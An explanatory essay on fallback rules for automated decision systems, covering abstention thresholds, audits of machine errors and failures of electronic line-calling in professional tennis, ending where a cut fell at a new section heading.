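# Fallback rules for automated systems: who decides when the machine gives no decision and when it gives a wrong one

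## Withholding a decision and deciding wrongly

An automated decision system is a machine or program that answers a question a person would otherwise have to answer, such as whether a tennis ball landed out, whether a stretch of railway track is clear, or whether a scan shows a tumour. All such systems sometimes fail, so the organisations that run them usually set a fallback rule, which determines in advance who or what decides when the system has failed.

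A system can fail by giving no decision on a case (an abstention) or by giving a wrong one (an error). It may abstain because its designers made it hold back when unsure or because it has broken down. Somebody still has to decide the case after an abstention, but after an error the case looks settled, and people may already have acted on the decision. Before the error can be corrected, someone has to notice it and have the standing to reopen the case. A rule that has a human decide whenever the machine gives no decision works well for abstentions but doesn't cover errors.

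### Four kinds of failure

Either failure can come with a warning or without one. A cash machine that shuts down and displays an "out of service" notice makes a signalled abstention, so the customer knows to use another machine. A smoke alarm with a flat battery makes an unsignalled abstention, since nobody in the house knows that it has stopped working. A bank's fraud filter that blocks an honest purchase makes a signalled error, because the cardholder knows at once that the filter is wrong. A supermarket till that charges last week's price for coffee makes an unsignalled error, at least until somebody reads the receipt.

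Whether a failure counts as signalled depends as much on the people nearby as on the machine. If a fraud filter blocks a subscription renewal at three in the morning, the cardholder may find out weeks later. Warning devices also fail, either by raising false alarms or by not going off when they should.

A program designed to abstain usually signals that it has done so by outputting a "reject" mark in place of an answer. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey of such programs, distinguish two reasons for declining to answer. A case may be ambiguous, such as a handwritten digit halfway between a 1 and a 7, or it may be too unlike the examples the program learned from, such as readings that only a broken sensor would send. A program that crashes may output nothing at all, not even a reject mark, so those cases are easily left out when the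 results are counted. For this reason, Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, a theoretical paper on software that reads invoices and bank statements, asks evaluators to count failed, timed-out and malformed outputs.

### When silence counts as a decision

Some systems signal only one of the two possible answers. A smoke alarm sounds for smoke and stays quiet for clean air. Electronic line-calling in tennis announces "out" and makes no sound when a ball lands in. People learn to treat silence as an answer, and they are right to while the system works. But a system that has failed or been switched off is also silent, as players found at Wimbledon in 2025, when operators had turned off part of the line-calling by mistake.

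This failure is hard to catch because silence is usually the correct answer. Suppose an alarm stops working in March and the house has no fire until November. For eight months it behaves as a working alarm would, so nobody has any reason to suspect the failure.

The default is the outcome that holds unless someone acts to change it. In a one-sided system, the default is the same as one of the two answers, so when the system abstains, that answer takes effect even though nobody chose it. Designers can prevent this by having the system give a positive signal for both answers, or by adding a regular sign that it is working, such as a lamp or a test message every minute, whose absence serves as a warning. Both measures turn an unsignalled abstention into a signalled one, but they don't do much about errors, since a smoke alarm's lamp stays lit even if its sensor is not sensitive enough to detect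 a smouldering sofa.

A blank cell in a written record creates the same problem. If the "deductions" field on a scanned remittance slip comes back empty, there may have been no deductions, a smudge may have hidden them, or the reading program may have crashed. A later payment program could well treat all three cases as zero. Lonkar therefore wants separate codes for missing, illegible, not applicable and not present, and wants a missing confidence score recorded as unavailable rather than zero.

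### What a fallback rule has to settle

A usable fallback rule specifies who learns of the failure, who decides, on what evidence, how quickly, what applies in the meantime, and who is responsible for the result. Many rules specify only who decides and leave the rest to custom.

An invented case in Lonkar gives a fuller answer. A program reads a bank statement and records an outgoing payroll payment of 480,000 rupees as money coming in. A separate check on the running balance shows that the sums no longer agree, so nobody has to find the error by chance. The case goes to a human reviewer with an image of the original entry and the column it came from. The reviewer can confirm the reading, correct it or mark the source as ambiguous, and the software logs the choice with a reason. The software posts nothing to the accounts until the reviewer has finished. The example covers most of the list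 but sets no deadline, even though payrolls have them.

An accounts clerk may have days to make a decision, while an umpire has seconds. A driver may have even less time in a handover, the transfer of a task from the system to a human while the task is under way. If a person needs more time than is available, the default determines the outcome, whoever the rule names as the decision-maker.

The answers also differ between abstentions and errors. A system that is unsure of a case can make a referral, passing the case to a human, who then starts from an open question. An error reaches a human only by some other route. Someone on duty may notice it and override the system, replacing its decision with their own, or an affected party may lodge a challenge, a formal request that someone check the decision. In both situations the person checking already has the machine's answer and may be subject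 to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output, or lack of output, without enough checking. Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct outputs. Lonkar recommends that evaluators count the machine errors reviewers catch, the errors they let through, the correct outputs they make wrong, and the cases they escalate, because the presence of a human checkpoint is not in itself evidence of safety.

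Authority to decide is separate from liability for harm. Authority belongs to whoever may settle the case at the time, while liability falls on whoever must later pay for the harm or explain the result to a court or regulator. A checkout assistant has the authority to cancel a wrong price, and the shop pays for the refund. That split is reasonable, since the assistant neither set the price nor chose the till. Making a reviewer liable for decisions they had neither the time nor the evidence to judge is much less reasonable. A sensible reviewer in that position will either reject nearly everything or approve whatever the machine proposes. Problems also arise when an operator controls the system's settings but bears none of the harm. The operator then has an incentive to treat errors as minor, although how often the system should abstain depends on how much harm its errors cause.

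### When abstaining is worth its cost

The standard answer to how often a system should withhold a decision comes from work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, considered type corrupted by wear or electrical noise and asked which reading system would do the least damage on average. Chow assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions. Highleyman (1962), crediting Chow with the general solution, set out a simple version in which each error has a fixed cost, each rejection a smaller one, and a correct answer none. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, trace the cost-based rule now in use to a later paper by Chow, published in 1970.

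The rule takes two lines to derive. Let *p* be the probability that the system's best answer to a case is wrong, *E* the cost of an error and *R* the cost of abstaining. If the system answers, the expected cost is *p* × *E*. If it abstains, the cost is *R*. So it should abstain when

*p* × *E* > *R*, which is the same as *p* > *R* / *E*.

Suppose an error costs 100 and abstaining leads to a human review that costs 5. The threshold for abstaining is then a 5/100, or 5%, chance of error. If the chance of error is 4%, answering has an expected cost of 4, which is less than the cost of a review. At 6%, the expected cost of answering is 6, so a review is the better choice. At exactly 5%, the two options have the same expected cost.

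The system does not need to know *p* precisely. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through a yes-or-no question where the penalty for abstaining is a fifth of the penalty for an error. The system should answer yes if the probability of yes is above 80%, no if it is below 20%, and otherwise abstain, so it gives the same answer whether the probability is 88% or 96%. On a yes-or-no question the better answer is wrong at most half the time, so abstaining is never better than answering once its penalty reaches half that for an error, a condition that Hendrickx and colleagues also note. If an examiner gives zero for both a wrong answer and a blank, guessing is the best policy, which is why some scoring rules for students and language models penalise wrong answers.

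No confidence threshold is therefore right for all uses. If the same error cost 1,000 and review still cost 5, the threshold for review would drop to a 0.5% chance of error. *Removable Defects* (2026) concludes that the threshold is an economic quantity, and that a system is badly built if its operators cannot reset the threshold as the stakes change.

The calculation so far assumes that the reviewer is never wrong. Lonkar adds the chance that an error remains after review. If the reviewer gets 3% of these cases wrong, a review costs 5 in fees and adds an expected loss of 3 from errors (3% of 100), for a total of 8. The threshold for review rises from 5% to 8%, so a case with a 6% chance of error, which was worth sending to a perfect reviewer, is now better left to the machine. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) gives the general rule that asking an expert is worthwhile when the expected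 reduction in loss is greater than the expert's fee.

The 3% must be the reviewer's error rate on the cases the system refers, which are likely to be the hard ones. A reviewer who gets 3% of ordinary cases wrong might well get 10% of the referred ones wrong, and then the threshold should be 15%. The reviewer's error rate can also change during a shift. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) derives the rule for an expert whose reliability varies over time. If there is no fee for consulting, the system should defer whenever the expert is currently at least as likely as the model to be right. An organisation that measured its reviewers only once, when they were fresh, is probably referring too many cases to them late in the day.

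Sometimes nobody can measure the harm of a wrong decision and the burden of withholding one in the same units. There is no obvious way to weigh a missed tumour against twenty minutes of a radiologist's time. Franc and colleagues describe two ways to handle this. The operator can set the highest acceptable error rate among the cases the system answers, and have it answer as many as that limit allows. Or the operator can set the share of cases the system must answer, and minimise the errors among them. They prove that both approaches lead to the same form of strategy as Chow's, which ranks cases by risk and abstains above a cut-off. The cut-off still implies how bad a review is relative to a mistake, even if nobody has stated it. If a hospital's staffing lets it review only the cases with more than a 20% chance of error, it is acting as though a review were a fifth as bad as a mistake.

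A more serious weakness is that Chow's rule assumes the true probability of error, while real systems only have estimates. Hendrickx and colleagues report that the rule is not appropriate for estimated scores, and prefer methods that set the threshold from the system's measured rates of right and wrong answers. Small errors in the estimates can have very large effects. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) set the penalty for a perfect review at 0.10 and for a wrong answer at 1, so the system should accept any answer with a confidence of at least 0.90. When the language model Qwen answered mathematics problems, an adjustment to its confidence scores lowered the highest from 0.900015 to 0.899516. All the accepted answers had scored between 0.90 and 0.900015, so the share accepted without review fell from 73% to zero.

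### Why reviewing abstentions does not find errors

Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases. It abstains on 100 and answers the other 9,900, getting 2% of those, or 198, wrong. Reviewers check only the 100 abstentions, and we assume for simplicity that they settle all of them correctly. They find none of the 198 errors, because those are all among the answered cases, which nobody sent them. If they also checked answered cases at random, they would find some errors, but on average only one for every 50 cases checked.

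| Cases checked | Number | Cost at 5 each | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All abstentions | 100 | 500 | 0 |
| A random 5% of the answered cases | 495 | 2,475 | about 10 |
| Every answered case | 9,900 | 49,500 | 198 |

If an error costs 100, the random audit costs 2,475 and catches errors worth about 1,000, while checking everything costs 49,500 and catches errors worth 19,800. Neither is worth its cost as a way of removing errors, as Chow's rule would predict for cases with an average error rate of 2% and a threshold of 5%. If the probabilities are right, the operator has in effect chosen to accept the 198 errors because preventing them would cost more. That may be sound accounting, but it leaves 198 people with wrong decisions in cases that nobody has looked at.

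The audit is worth doing mainly because it measures the error rate. About 10 errors in 495 cases suggests a rate of about 2%, although chance alone could easily make the count anything from 4 to 16. By a formula that Lonkar gives for independent cases, an auditor who finds no errors in 495 can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 0.6%, which would still allow some 60 errors among the 9,900. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 cases without an error, and more if the cases resemble one another, as invoices from one supplier do.

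Checking the answers in which the system had least confidence improves on a random audit only for errors that the system's own scores hint at. It misses errors made with high confidence. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) discusses an image classifier that confidently labels a light-furred dog as a cat after training on pictures of light-furred cats and dark-furred dogs. Such errors also do more harm, because operators put the fewest safeguards behind the answers they have most reason to trust. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) makes the related point that confidence scores are typically uninformative about where these errors lie, so the search for them has to use something else.

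*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. A human checks every case whose confidence falls below a threshold, plus a random sample of the confident cases. If 5% of the confident cases are sampled, each error found there counts as 20, because about 19 others like it have gone unseen. In the example above, 10 errors found would stand for roughly 200. Each error found in the sample raises the threshold, sending more cases to a human, while each error found among the low-confidence cases lowers it slightly. As long as errors keep turning up at a steady rate, the share that escapes checking settles near the level the operator chose, even if the confidence scores are poor.

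Poor scores do increase the number of cases the operator must check to keep the guarantee. If the scores carried no information, the operator would have to check about nine tenths of all cases to let no more than a tenth of the errors escape. Good scores greatly reduce that share. Gibbs and colleagues tested three versions of the method on two sets of language-model responses to unsafe requests, using GPT-5.4 for the confidence scores and human labels in place of the auditor. On the larger set, of 7,040 responses, all three kept the share of missed errors close to the target. On the other, which included requests disguised to fool automated judges, two of the three missed slightly more errors than the target allowed. The method also assumes that the auditor is always right, and an auditor with the 3% error rate of the earlier example would weaken the guarantee.

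Challenges can reveal errors that confidence scores miss, because the people affected by a decision often have evidence the scores don't reflect. A shopper who was charged last week's higher price for coffee may come back with the receipt. A shopper who was charged too little has no reason to, so an organisation that counts its errors by complaints will undercount those in the customer's favour.

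## Tennis: when the line-calling system makes no call

Most top professional tennis tournaments now use live electronic line calling, or Live ELC. Cameras around the court track the ball, a computer works out where it bounced, and a recorded voice says "out" if it landed beyond the line. When the ball is in, the system makes no sound and the players carry on. The ATP, which runs the men's professional tour, adopted Live ELC for all its tournaments from 2025, after several seasons of mixing it with line judges. The 2026 text of ATP's *Personnel*, the rulebook chapter on officials, makes it mandatory at every ATP Tour event.

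Since silence means "in", a ball the system has missed sounds the same as a good one. The International Tennis Federation's procedures for match officials require a line judge who cannot make a call to give a prompt "unsighted" signal, so that the chair umpire knows the call is open (ITF, 2025). When a live system loses the ball, the umpire gets no such signal unless somebody in the control booth notices and speaks up.

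### Which official decides what

The chair umpire decides questions of fact, meaning what happened on a given shot. The ITF's list of the umpire's duties includes calling the lines when there are no line judges. This is the basis of the umpire's authority to make the call when the system makes none.

The review official sits in a booth with the system's operators, watches its status and talks to the umpire by radio. The official runs at least one test review during the warm-up and confirms with the operators before the first point that everything works. If the system fails later, the review official must tell the umpire and the supervisor immediately.

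The supervisor (at the Grand Slams, the referee) has the final say on how to interpret the rules and on whether and where a match continues. A player may appeal to the supervisor on a point of tennis law but not on a question of fact, and the supervisor must accept the facts as the umpire states them. So when the system makes no call, a player can appeal if they think the umpire applied the wrong rule, but not if they think the umpire misjudged whether the ball was in.

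Grand Slam Tennis' *2026 Official Grand Slam Rule Book* (2026), which covers Wimbledon and the other three major tournaments, divides authority in the same way. It also adopts the ITF's procedures, except where the four tournaments have specified different ones.

### An original call, or none

The ITF distinguishes two kinds of system. With Review ELC, line judges stay on court and make the calls, and a player who disagrees can ask for an electronic check. Each player may have three unsuccessful checks per set, plus one more in a tie-break. With Live ELC there are no line judges and the system makes every call.

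If a review system cannot produce a result for any reason, the original call stands. The French text of the current edition, ITF (2026), keeps this rule, and Tennis Canada's *Review Electronic Line Calling Procedures for Players* (2026) applies it to the country's junior championships in nearly the same words. If the whole review system breaks down, the umpire tells the players that no checks are available, and the match continues. In both cases there is still a decision, because a person assigned to watch that line has already made the call.

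Live electronic calling removes the line judge, so when the system makes no call, there is no human call to fall back on. Under the ATP's rule, as the tennis news site Open Court (2024) described it, the chair umpire made the call. If the umpire was not completely sure, the players replayed the point. Both steps applied only if the ball ended the point or a player stopped playing because of it. Wimbledon used the same two steps in 2025.

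The umpire has very little time to do this. Under the ITF's rules on correcting a line judge, the umpire should make the call almost simultaneously with the mistake and must not change a call because a player has protested. An umpire who waits to hear whether the machine calls "out" will probably notice the silence too late.

To overrule a line judge, an umpire must be certain beyond reasonable doubt. If the line judge called the ball good, the umpire must have seen a gap between ball and line. This strict test makes sense when the line judge had the better view, since a doubtful overrule would often replace a right call with a wrong one. When the system has made no call, there is no better-placed judgement to protect, so the umpire has more reason to rely on a best guess. But an umpire who treats the missing call as a decision will apply the strict test anyway. The Grand Slam and ATP texts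 on overruling still refer only to line umpires, so they don't settle how sure the umpire must be when the system makes no call.

### When the whole system stops

A complete breakdown of Live ELC stops the match. Under the ITF's procedures, the review official immediately contacts the chair umpire, brings in the supervisor, and stays in radio contact with both, giving them an estimate of how long the repair will take. The supervisor then decides how, when and where the match resumes. If the repair will take too long, the supervisor can suspend or postpone the match, move it to another court, bring in line judges if any are available, or have the chair umpire call every line alone. The 2026 edition of the procedures keeps the same steps.

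This fallback rule is fuller than the one for a single missed ball. The right people learn of the failure, one of them has clear authority, and nobody plays a point in the meantime. But some of the options are more limited than they look. Once a match has started, a Grand Slam referee can generally move it only if the players agree. The exception is when bad weather or another unavoidable disruption makes a move necessary to finish the event or to spare a player two singles matches in a day.

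Line judges may also be hard to find. Open Court reports that at the 2024 tournament in Montreal, several people who had called lines there for years were working as unpaid ushers and security staff. Most line judges have other careers and officiate at small events for almost nothing, with a week at a big tournament as the reward. Open Court asks whether they will keep doing so without it. If they stop, a rule that calls for "line judges, if available" will in practice leave the chair umpire to call every line alone.

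### Montreal and Cincinnati, August 2024

Two incidents a week apart showed a gap in the ATP's rule. In Montreal, Frances Tiafoe was serving to Alejandro Tabilo at 4–5 and 30-all when Tabilo hit a return that looked well long. The system made no call and the rally continued. The umpire, Mohamed Lahyani, learned over the radio that the ball had been out, but ordered a replay of the point. An out call would have given Tiafoe a game point for 5–5. He double-faulted on the replayed point, which gave Tabilo set point, and went on to lose the set.

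In Cincinnati the following week, Taylor Fritz was playing Brandon Nakashima. At 3–2 and 30-all, Nakashima hit a forehand long, again without a call, and the two played on until they heard "stop, stop", the instruction that halts play when something has gone wrong with the line calling. A video replay confirmed that the forehand had been out. The umpire, Greg Allensworth, said the players had to replay the point because of the delay.

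In Open Court's view, both umpires followed the rulebook. The rule treated a missed electronic call much like a doubtful call on clay, where a player who thinks a ball was out has to stop playing and ask. Neither Tiafoe nor Fritz had stopped, so neither had a claim to the point. Fritz found it absurd to be expected to stop when a machine was calling the lines, and he had a good argument. Live calling helps players because they can keep hitting until they hear "out". A player who stops on a good ball loses the point, so the rule made players risk the point on their own eyesight when the machine had failed.

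The replays were harder to defend because by then the officials knew the ball had landed out. An out ball ends the point, so the later shots in the rally did not count. The system had made no call when the ball bounced, but the umpire had reliable evidence by the time he had to decide, and the rule gave him no way to use it.

On 15 August 2024 the ATP changed the rule so that if the review official finds during a rally that the system failed to call an earlier ball out, the official's decision stands. The official, who has the evidence, now makes the decision, and the player no longer has to stop play.

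The ITF's procedures for 2025 and 2026 contain a similar but more detailed rule. Open Court reported that the system automatically issued the "stop, stop" in Cincinnati, while the ITF describes a button that the review official presses.

| What officials discover | What happens |
|---|---|
| During a rally, that an earlier shot was out | The "out" call stands if the review official confirms it before the server starts the next point |
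| During a rally, that the second serve was out | The server loses the point |
| During a rally, that the first serve was out | The server plays the first serve again if confirming the call caused a delay |
| After the point, a player questions an earlier shot | The player cannot have a review, because only the final shot is open to one |

The exception for first serves presumably exists because a long interruption disadvantages a player who is about to hit a second serve. The deadline prevents officials from revising a game after several more points have been played.

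The rule for earlier shots applies only if the review official confirms that the system was working correctly, a condition that mattered a great deal the following summer. In Montreal and Cincinnati, the officials could establish where the ball had landed, and only the announcement was missing. If the system has not tracked the ball at all, the review official cannot confirm that it was working correctly.

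### Wimbledon, 6 July 2025

In 2025 Wimbledon used live electronic line calling instead of line judges for the first time. On the first Sunday, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova of Russia played Sonay Kartal of Britain on Centre Court in the fourth round. At 4–4 in the first set, Pavlyuchenkova had a game point on her serve. Kartal hit a shot that television pictures showed landing beyond the baseline, but the system made no call. The umpire, Nico Helwerth, stopped the point and consulted the review official. The system had not tracked the ball, so Helwerth ordered the point replayed.

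Pavlyuchenkova lost the replayed point and then the game, so Kartal led 5–4 when Pavlyuchenkova should have. Pavlyuchenkova told the umpire that they had stolen the game from her. She still won the set on a tie-break and the match in two sets, which is probably why the incident led to a change of software rather than a longer dispute about the result.

The All England Club, which runs Wimbledon, said afterwards that the system's operators had mistakenly switched it off on part of the server's side of the court for one game. The system missed three "out" calls there in that game. Nobody had told Helwerth that it was off. He called two of the balls out himself, and the third was Kartal's shot on game point.

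In the terms of the previous section, this was an unsignalled abstention. The system kept calling balls on the rest of the court, so everything sounded normal. The ITF's required pre-match checks would not have caught the fault, because it began after play had started. The duty to report a malfunction immediately did not help either, because officials can only report a malfunction they know about. The two balls that Helwerth called might have alerted someone. When a system that is supposed to call every line stays silent on a ball that is clearly out, the umpire has good evidence that it isn't working there. But nobody stopped play to ask, even after two such calls in a few minutes.

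The club responded by removing the operators' ability to switch off ball tracking by hand, which should prevent a repeat of this mistake. But a blocked camera or a software fault could also leave part of a court uncovered, and the umpire would still depend on the booth to notice. A small light on the umpire's chair, lit only while the system is tracking the whole court, would show the umpire when tracking was lost, whatever the cause.

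### Was the replay fair?

One reason to replay the point is that the officials had no measurement of the bounce. Helwerth could not overrule the system, since it had made no call, and he could not ask a line judge. If he was unsure, giving the point to either player would have been a guess, and on a game point in front of a British crowd it would have looked like favouritism whichever way it went. A replay returns both players to the last score that everyone accepts. It is quick, it is the same for every player, and it does not depend on how brave the umpire is. Television footage is not an easy substitute, because a broadcast camera at an angle can mislead on a close ball and some courts have far better coverage than others.

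However, a replay disadvantages a player who has already won the point. Suppose a server wins 60% of the points she serves. From deuce she has to win two points in a row before her opponent does, so her chance of winning the game is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%. At advantage, her chance is 60% plus 69% of the remaining 40%, or about 88%. If she wins the next point but has to replay it, her chance of winning the game falls from 100% to 88%. The loss is larger at 30-all, which is equivalent to deuce. Tiafoe should have been at 40–30, with an 88% chance on these numbers, and the replay put him back to 69%.

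Pavlyuchenkova objected that the umpire, Helwerth, could have made the call himself. She said after the match that he had told her he too had seen the ball out. If that is right, he had the authority and some basis to give her the point, but he ordered a replay because he thought he needed to be more certain than he was.

A rough calculation suggests that the rule requires too much certainty. Suppose the server deserves the whole point if the ball was out, and half a point if it was in, because the rally was then even. A replay is worth 0.6 of a point to her. If the umpire is 90% sure that the ball was out, giving her the point is wrong one time in ten, by half a point, for an average error of 0.05. A replay gives her 0.4 too little nine times in ten and 0.1 too much otherwise, for an average error of 0.37. The two options have the same average error only when the umpire thinks the ball was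 as likely in as out.

So an umpire who is nearly sure should usually make the call, and replay the point only when they couldn't judge the ball. The calculation assumes that umpires are as accurate as they are confident, which is generous to them, and it ignores the value of a rule that players can predict. Those are reasons to require somewhat more than an even chance that the call is right, but they don't come close to justifying a demand for complete certainty.

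### A mark on the clay

On clay, the ball leaves a mark that is often better evidence than anyone's eyesight. In a match between Peyton Stearns and Nuria Brancaccio at the Italian Open in Rome in May 2025, the system had not been tracking the ball, so the umpire was able to inspect the mark. If the system had made a call, the rules would have barred the umpire from checking it against the mark.

The mark gives the umpire another option before a replay, and it does not depend on the cameras, the software or the people in the booth. But the umpire has to find the right mark among many. The ITF's inspection procedure lets the umpire ask a line judge to help find it, which is impossible when there are no line judges. Under the same procedure, the original call stands if the officials can't find or read the mark. When the live system has missed the ball, there is no original call, so if the mark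 is unreadable, the umpire has to make the call or replay the point, as on grass.

### Do umpires lose the habit of calling lines?

All these rules ultimately depend on the chair umpire being ready to call a ball that the machine has missed. Open Court claims that umpires are losing that readiness. Live calls are almost always right and players cannot appeal them, so an umpire on a big court may go for weeks without intervening. Umpires at lower levels often call every line from the chair and develop quick reactions. On Open Court's account, those reactions dulled when players gained the right to electronic reviews, and live calling has almost eliminated them. There is a similar worry about airline pilots who seldom fly by hand.

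The evidence for the claim is thin. Open Court relies on conversations with several unnamed umpires and on the Cincinnati match, where Allensworth told Fritz that he had thought Nakashima's forehand was out but had not called it. That fits a lost habit, but it fits equally well with automation bias, in which an umpire assumes that the machine saw the ball better than he did. Practice might restore the habit, but an umpire who trusts the system too much needs to know when it isn't working.

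Wimbledon provides some evidence on the other side. Helwerth called two of the three missed balls with no warning that he would have to, so he had evidently kept the habit. He did not call the third, when a call would have decided a game. Earlier, at Delray Beach in January 2021, Fergus Murphy overruled a badly wrong "out" call in a doubles match and radioed the operators to check that they had set the system for doubles. Nobody appears to have counted how often umpires step in after a missed call, or compared umpires who mostly use live systems with those who still call lines themselves.

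The loss of line judges has also left the umpire with fewer witnesses. Open Court describes a match in August 2024 in which Erika Andreeva put up her hand to stop play because a wasp or bee was bothering her as Marina Stakusic prepared to serve. The umpire was watching Stakusic and did not see the hand. Andreeva attempted an awkward return and lost the point, and the umpire said he could do nothing about something he had not seen. A line judge near her could have confirmed what had happened, and the players could have replayed the point. Tournaments with live calling provide match assistants, who help the umpire with problems on and off the court, but they do not stand behind every line.

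If the habit does fade, it has probably faded further since Open Court wrote about it in 2024. The site made an exception for much of the clay-court season, when umpires still had line judges to overrule and marks to inspect. In 2025 the ATP adopted live calling on every surface, so umpires on the men's main tour have lost that annual practice too.

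## Tennis: when the system's call looks wrong

A chair umpire may make a call when the system fails to make one, but may not overturn the system's call. At the Madrid Open in April 2026, Elena Rybakina, the world number two, was playing Zheng Qinwen on clay. Zheng was serving at 3–4 and 30–0 in the second set when she hit a serve that the system treated as an ace. The women's tour, the WTA, wrote in its match report that the mark appeared well out. Rybakina pointed to it and asked the umpire, Julie Kjendlie, to come down and look. According to MyJoyOnline, Kjendlie said she could not and had to go with the system.

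Zheng won the game to love, but Rybakina took the set and then the match. She said afterwards that there had been no mark anywhere near the spot shown on television. If she was right, the system had put the bounce in the wrong place, which is a more serious error than miscalling a close ball.

Other players have had the same answer in Madrid. In 2025 Alexander Zverev was penalized for unsportsmanlike conduct after photographing a contested mark during his match with Alejandro Davidovich Fokina, according to SuperSport's *Rybakina hits out at line calling system after Madrid row* (2026). At the same tournament Alex Eala lost a point to an Iga Świątek serve whose mark showed it was out, according to Ubiratã Online (2026). *No ELC at Roland Garros?* (2026), an article on tennis.com, describes two more cases from 2026. Zverev stopped mid-rally because a forehand by Terence Atmane had landed beyond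 the baseline without being called out, and the umpire again declined to inspect the mark. Luciano Darderi also asked for a mark to be inspected, without success, in a match he lost to Francisco Cerúndolo.

In most of these disputes, the player objected when the system made no call. An umpire can't tell from the chair whether the system measured the ball as in or failed to track it, and may read the mark only if the system failed to track the ball, as in Rome in 2025. So an umpire who refuses to look at the mark needs to know from the control booth which happened.

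### Why the call is final

Players cannot appeal to the supervisor about where a ball bounced. The ITF lets chair umpires overrule only line umpires, whom live electronic calling has replaced. Under ITF rules, the result of an electronic review becomes the umpire's final decision, and nobody can appeal it. The ITF's *Duties and Procedures for Officials* (2026) keeps that rule, and Tennis Canada applies it to juniors.

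The ban on reading marks began with review systems, which work alongside line judges. When a clay-court tournament uses one, the ITF allows no mark inspections but gives players unlimited electronic reviews. A player who rubs out the mark before the image appears concedes the call. Under live calling, a player can still ask for a review of the shot that ended the point, but the image comes from the same system that made the call. So do the replays that tournaments show to the crowd. Since February 2026, the ATP (2026) has required automatic replays on video boards, where the equipment exists, for point-ending shots that are out by 15 centimetres or less. These replays show what the system measured, so they can't reveal a measurement error.

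An umpire's decision on clay is also final once the umpire has identified and read the mark. Players have 25 seconds between points, and the umpire has to fit the request, the check and the restart into that time unless there is a reason to extend it. The final decision must therefore come quickly, and the ATP gave it to the machine for accuracy and consistency across tournaments, courts and surfaces.

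The ITF allows officials to correct one kind of wrong output, an announced call that doesn't match the system's own measurement. When the picture in a review shows the ball out but the caption reads "IN", or the reverse, the umpire contacts the review official, who confirms with the operator how far the ball was from the line. That distance decides the call.

### What a clay mark can and cannot prove

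One argument for ignoring marks is that they can mislead, and the ITF's *Electronic Line-Calling Systems* (2026), its rules for testing the equipment, explains how. A ball touches the court for less than a hundredth of a second, but in that time it flattens and slides or rolls. The harder it comes down, the larger the patch of ground it touches, so a fast ball may touch a line that a slower one on the same path would miss. How far it slides or rolls depends on its speed, angle and spin and on the surface. On clay, the particles the ball hits push others it never touched, which can make the mark larger than the area of contact. On a hard court the mark can be too small, because the ball may not press hard enough to leave one until a moment after it lands.

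This account doesn't fit the Madrid disputes very well. A mark larger than the area the ball touched can make an out ball look in, because the extra disturbed clay reaches the line, but the players in Madrid were pointing to marks that looked out. If such a mark still leaves a gap, the ball was at least as far out as it looks. Sliding can explain a narrow gap, because a ball that clips the back edge of the line and slides off may leave most of its mark beyond the line. But that mark should still begin very close to the line.

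A wide gap therefore probably means either that the player found a mark left by another ball or that the system put the bounce in the wrong place. Officials also misidentify marks. *No ELC at Roland Garros?* mentions a point in Rome that the umpire Mohamed Lahyani awarded to Fabio Fognini after picking the wrong mark.

When a ball mark and the system disagree, the size of the difference matters a great deal. The ITF allows a top-level system an average discrepancy of up to 5 millimetres on any one line and a maximum of 10. Testers usually fire balls from a cannon three to five metres away, at least ten at each of five or more places on the court, and compare the system's readings with high-speed video. If a mark differs by a few millimetres from the reading of a system that meets those limits, the system is much better evidence. A difference of several centimetres means that either the mark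 or the measurement is badly wrong. The test results are little help in telling which, because they measure the system's precision when it is working and give little indication of how often it malfunctions in a match.

### Should umpires correct gross errors?

The French Open is the only Grand Slam tournament that still uses line judges, and its umpires check contested marks when players ask, according to Sky Sports' *French Open will retain human line judges for 2026*. A call in the 2024 men's final there gives some support to those who want the machine's call to be final. In the fifth set, a line judge called Carlos Alcaraz's second serve out, and the umpire inspected the mark and overruled the call. Television tracking showed the ball out, but by less than the technology's margin of error of about 3 millimetres. Alcaraz won the point and went on to beat Zverev for the title.

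In 2026 Casper Ruud led João Fonseca 8–7 in a second-set tie-break when Fonseca hit a forehand down the line. An out call would have given Ruud the set. The umpire came down to check the mark and ruled the ball in, and Fonseca went on to win the tie-break and the match. The San Mateo Daily Journal reported that television tracking had shown the ball out. The case is weak evidence against relying on marks, because the reliability of such tracking systems on clay is itself in dispute. The tournament's director, Amélie Mauresmo, said that the earlier clay events had shown that reliability "is not absolute", and that she still preferred humans.

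*No ELC at Roland Garros?* argues that the tours should reconsider the ban on overruling electronic calls at clay events, because the evidence of a mistake has too often been indisputable. On this view, making an official ignore a plainly visible mistake reduces trust in the system more than an occasional correction would. According to the article, pundits and officials think electronic calling may be less accurate on clay, where the surface is loose and every mark has a different shape.

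But the wrong mark looks just as indisputable as the right one. Suppose players ask for 100 inspections, and the system was badly wrong in two of those cases. An umpire who always finds the right mark corrects both errors and does no harm. An umpire who is misled by the wrong mark in 3% of the other 98 cases also corrects both errors but reverses about three correct calls, so the players would have been better off with the ban. At 1%, the umpire corrects two calls and wrongly reverses about one. Whether the ban helps depends on whether umpires misread marks more often than the system badly misplaces balls, and neither rate appears to be public. A limit on unsuccessful requests would help, since players would save their requests for marks they were sure of, and more of the inspections would concern real errors.

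A second objection is that overruling would apply only on clay and would bring back the reliance on umpires' eyesight that live calling was supposed to end. Both points are true, but clay has always had its own procedure, and umpires already read marks when the system loses track of the ball.

A narrower rule might meet most of the objections. When a player points to a wide gap, the review official could check whether the main and spare systems agree on the bounce and whether an ordinary camera view is consistent with it. If either check fails, the officials could withdraw the call and treat the ball as one the system had missed, so the umpire could use the mark. The machine's call would still stand for balls within about a centimetre of the line. The check would take time and would work better on courts with good cameras, but it would add some evidence that didn't come from the disputed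 measurement.

Zverev still supports electronic calling. He thought something was wrong with the system in Madrid, and said electronic calling had worked well in the preceding weeks at events such as Monte Carlo and Munich. If he is right, testing the Madrid system would do more good than giving umpires a new power.

### A "fault" in the middle of a rally

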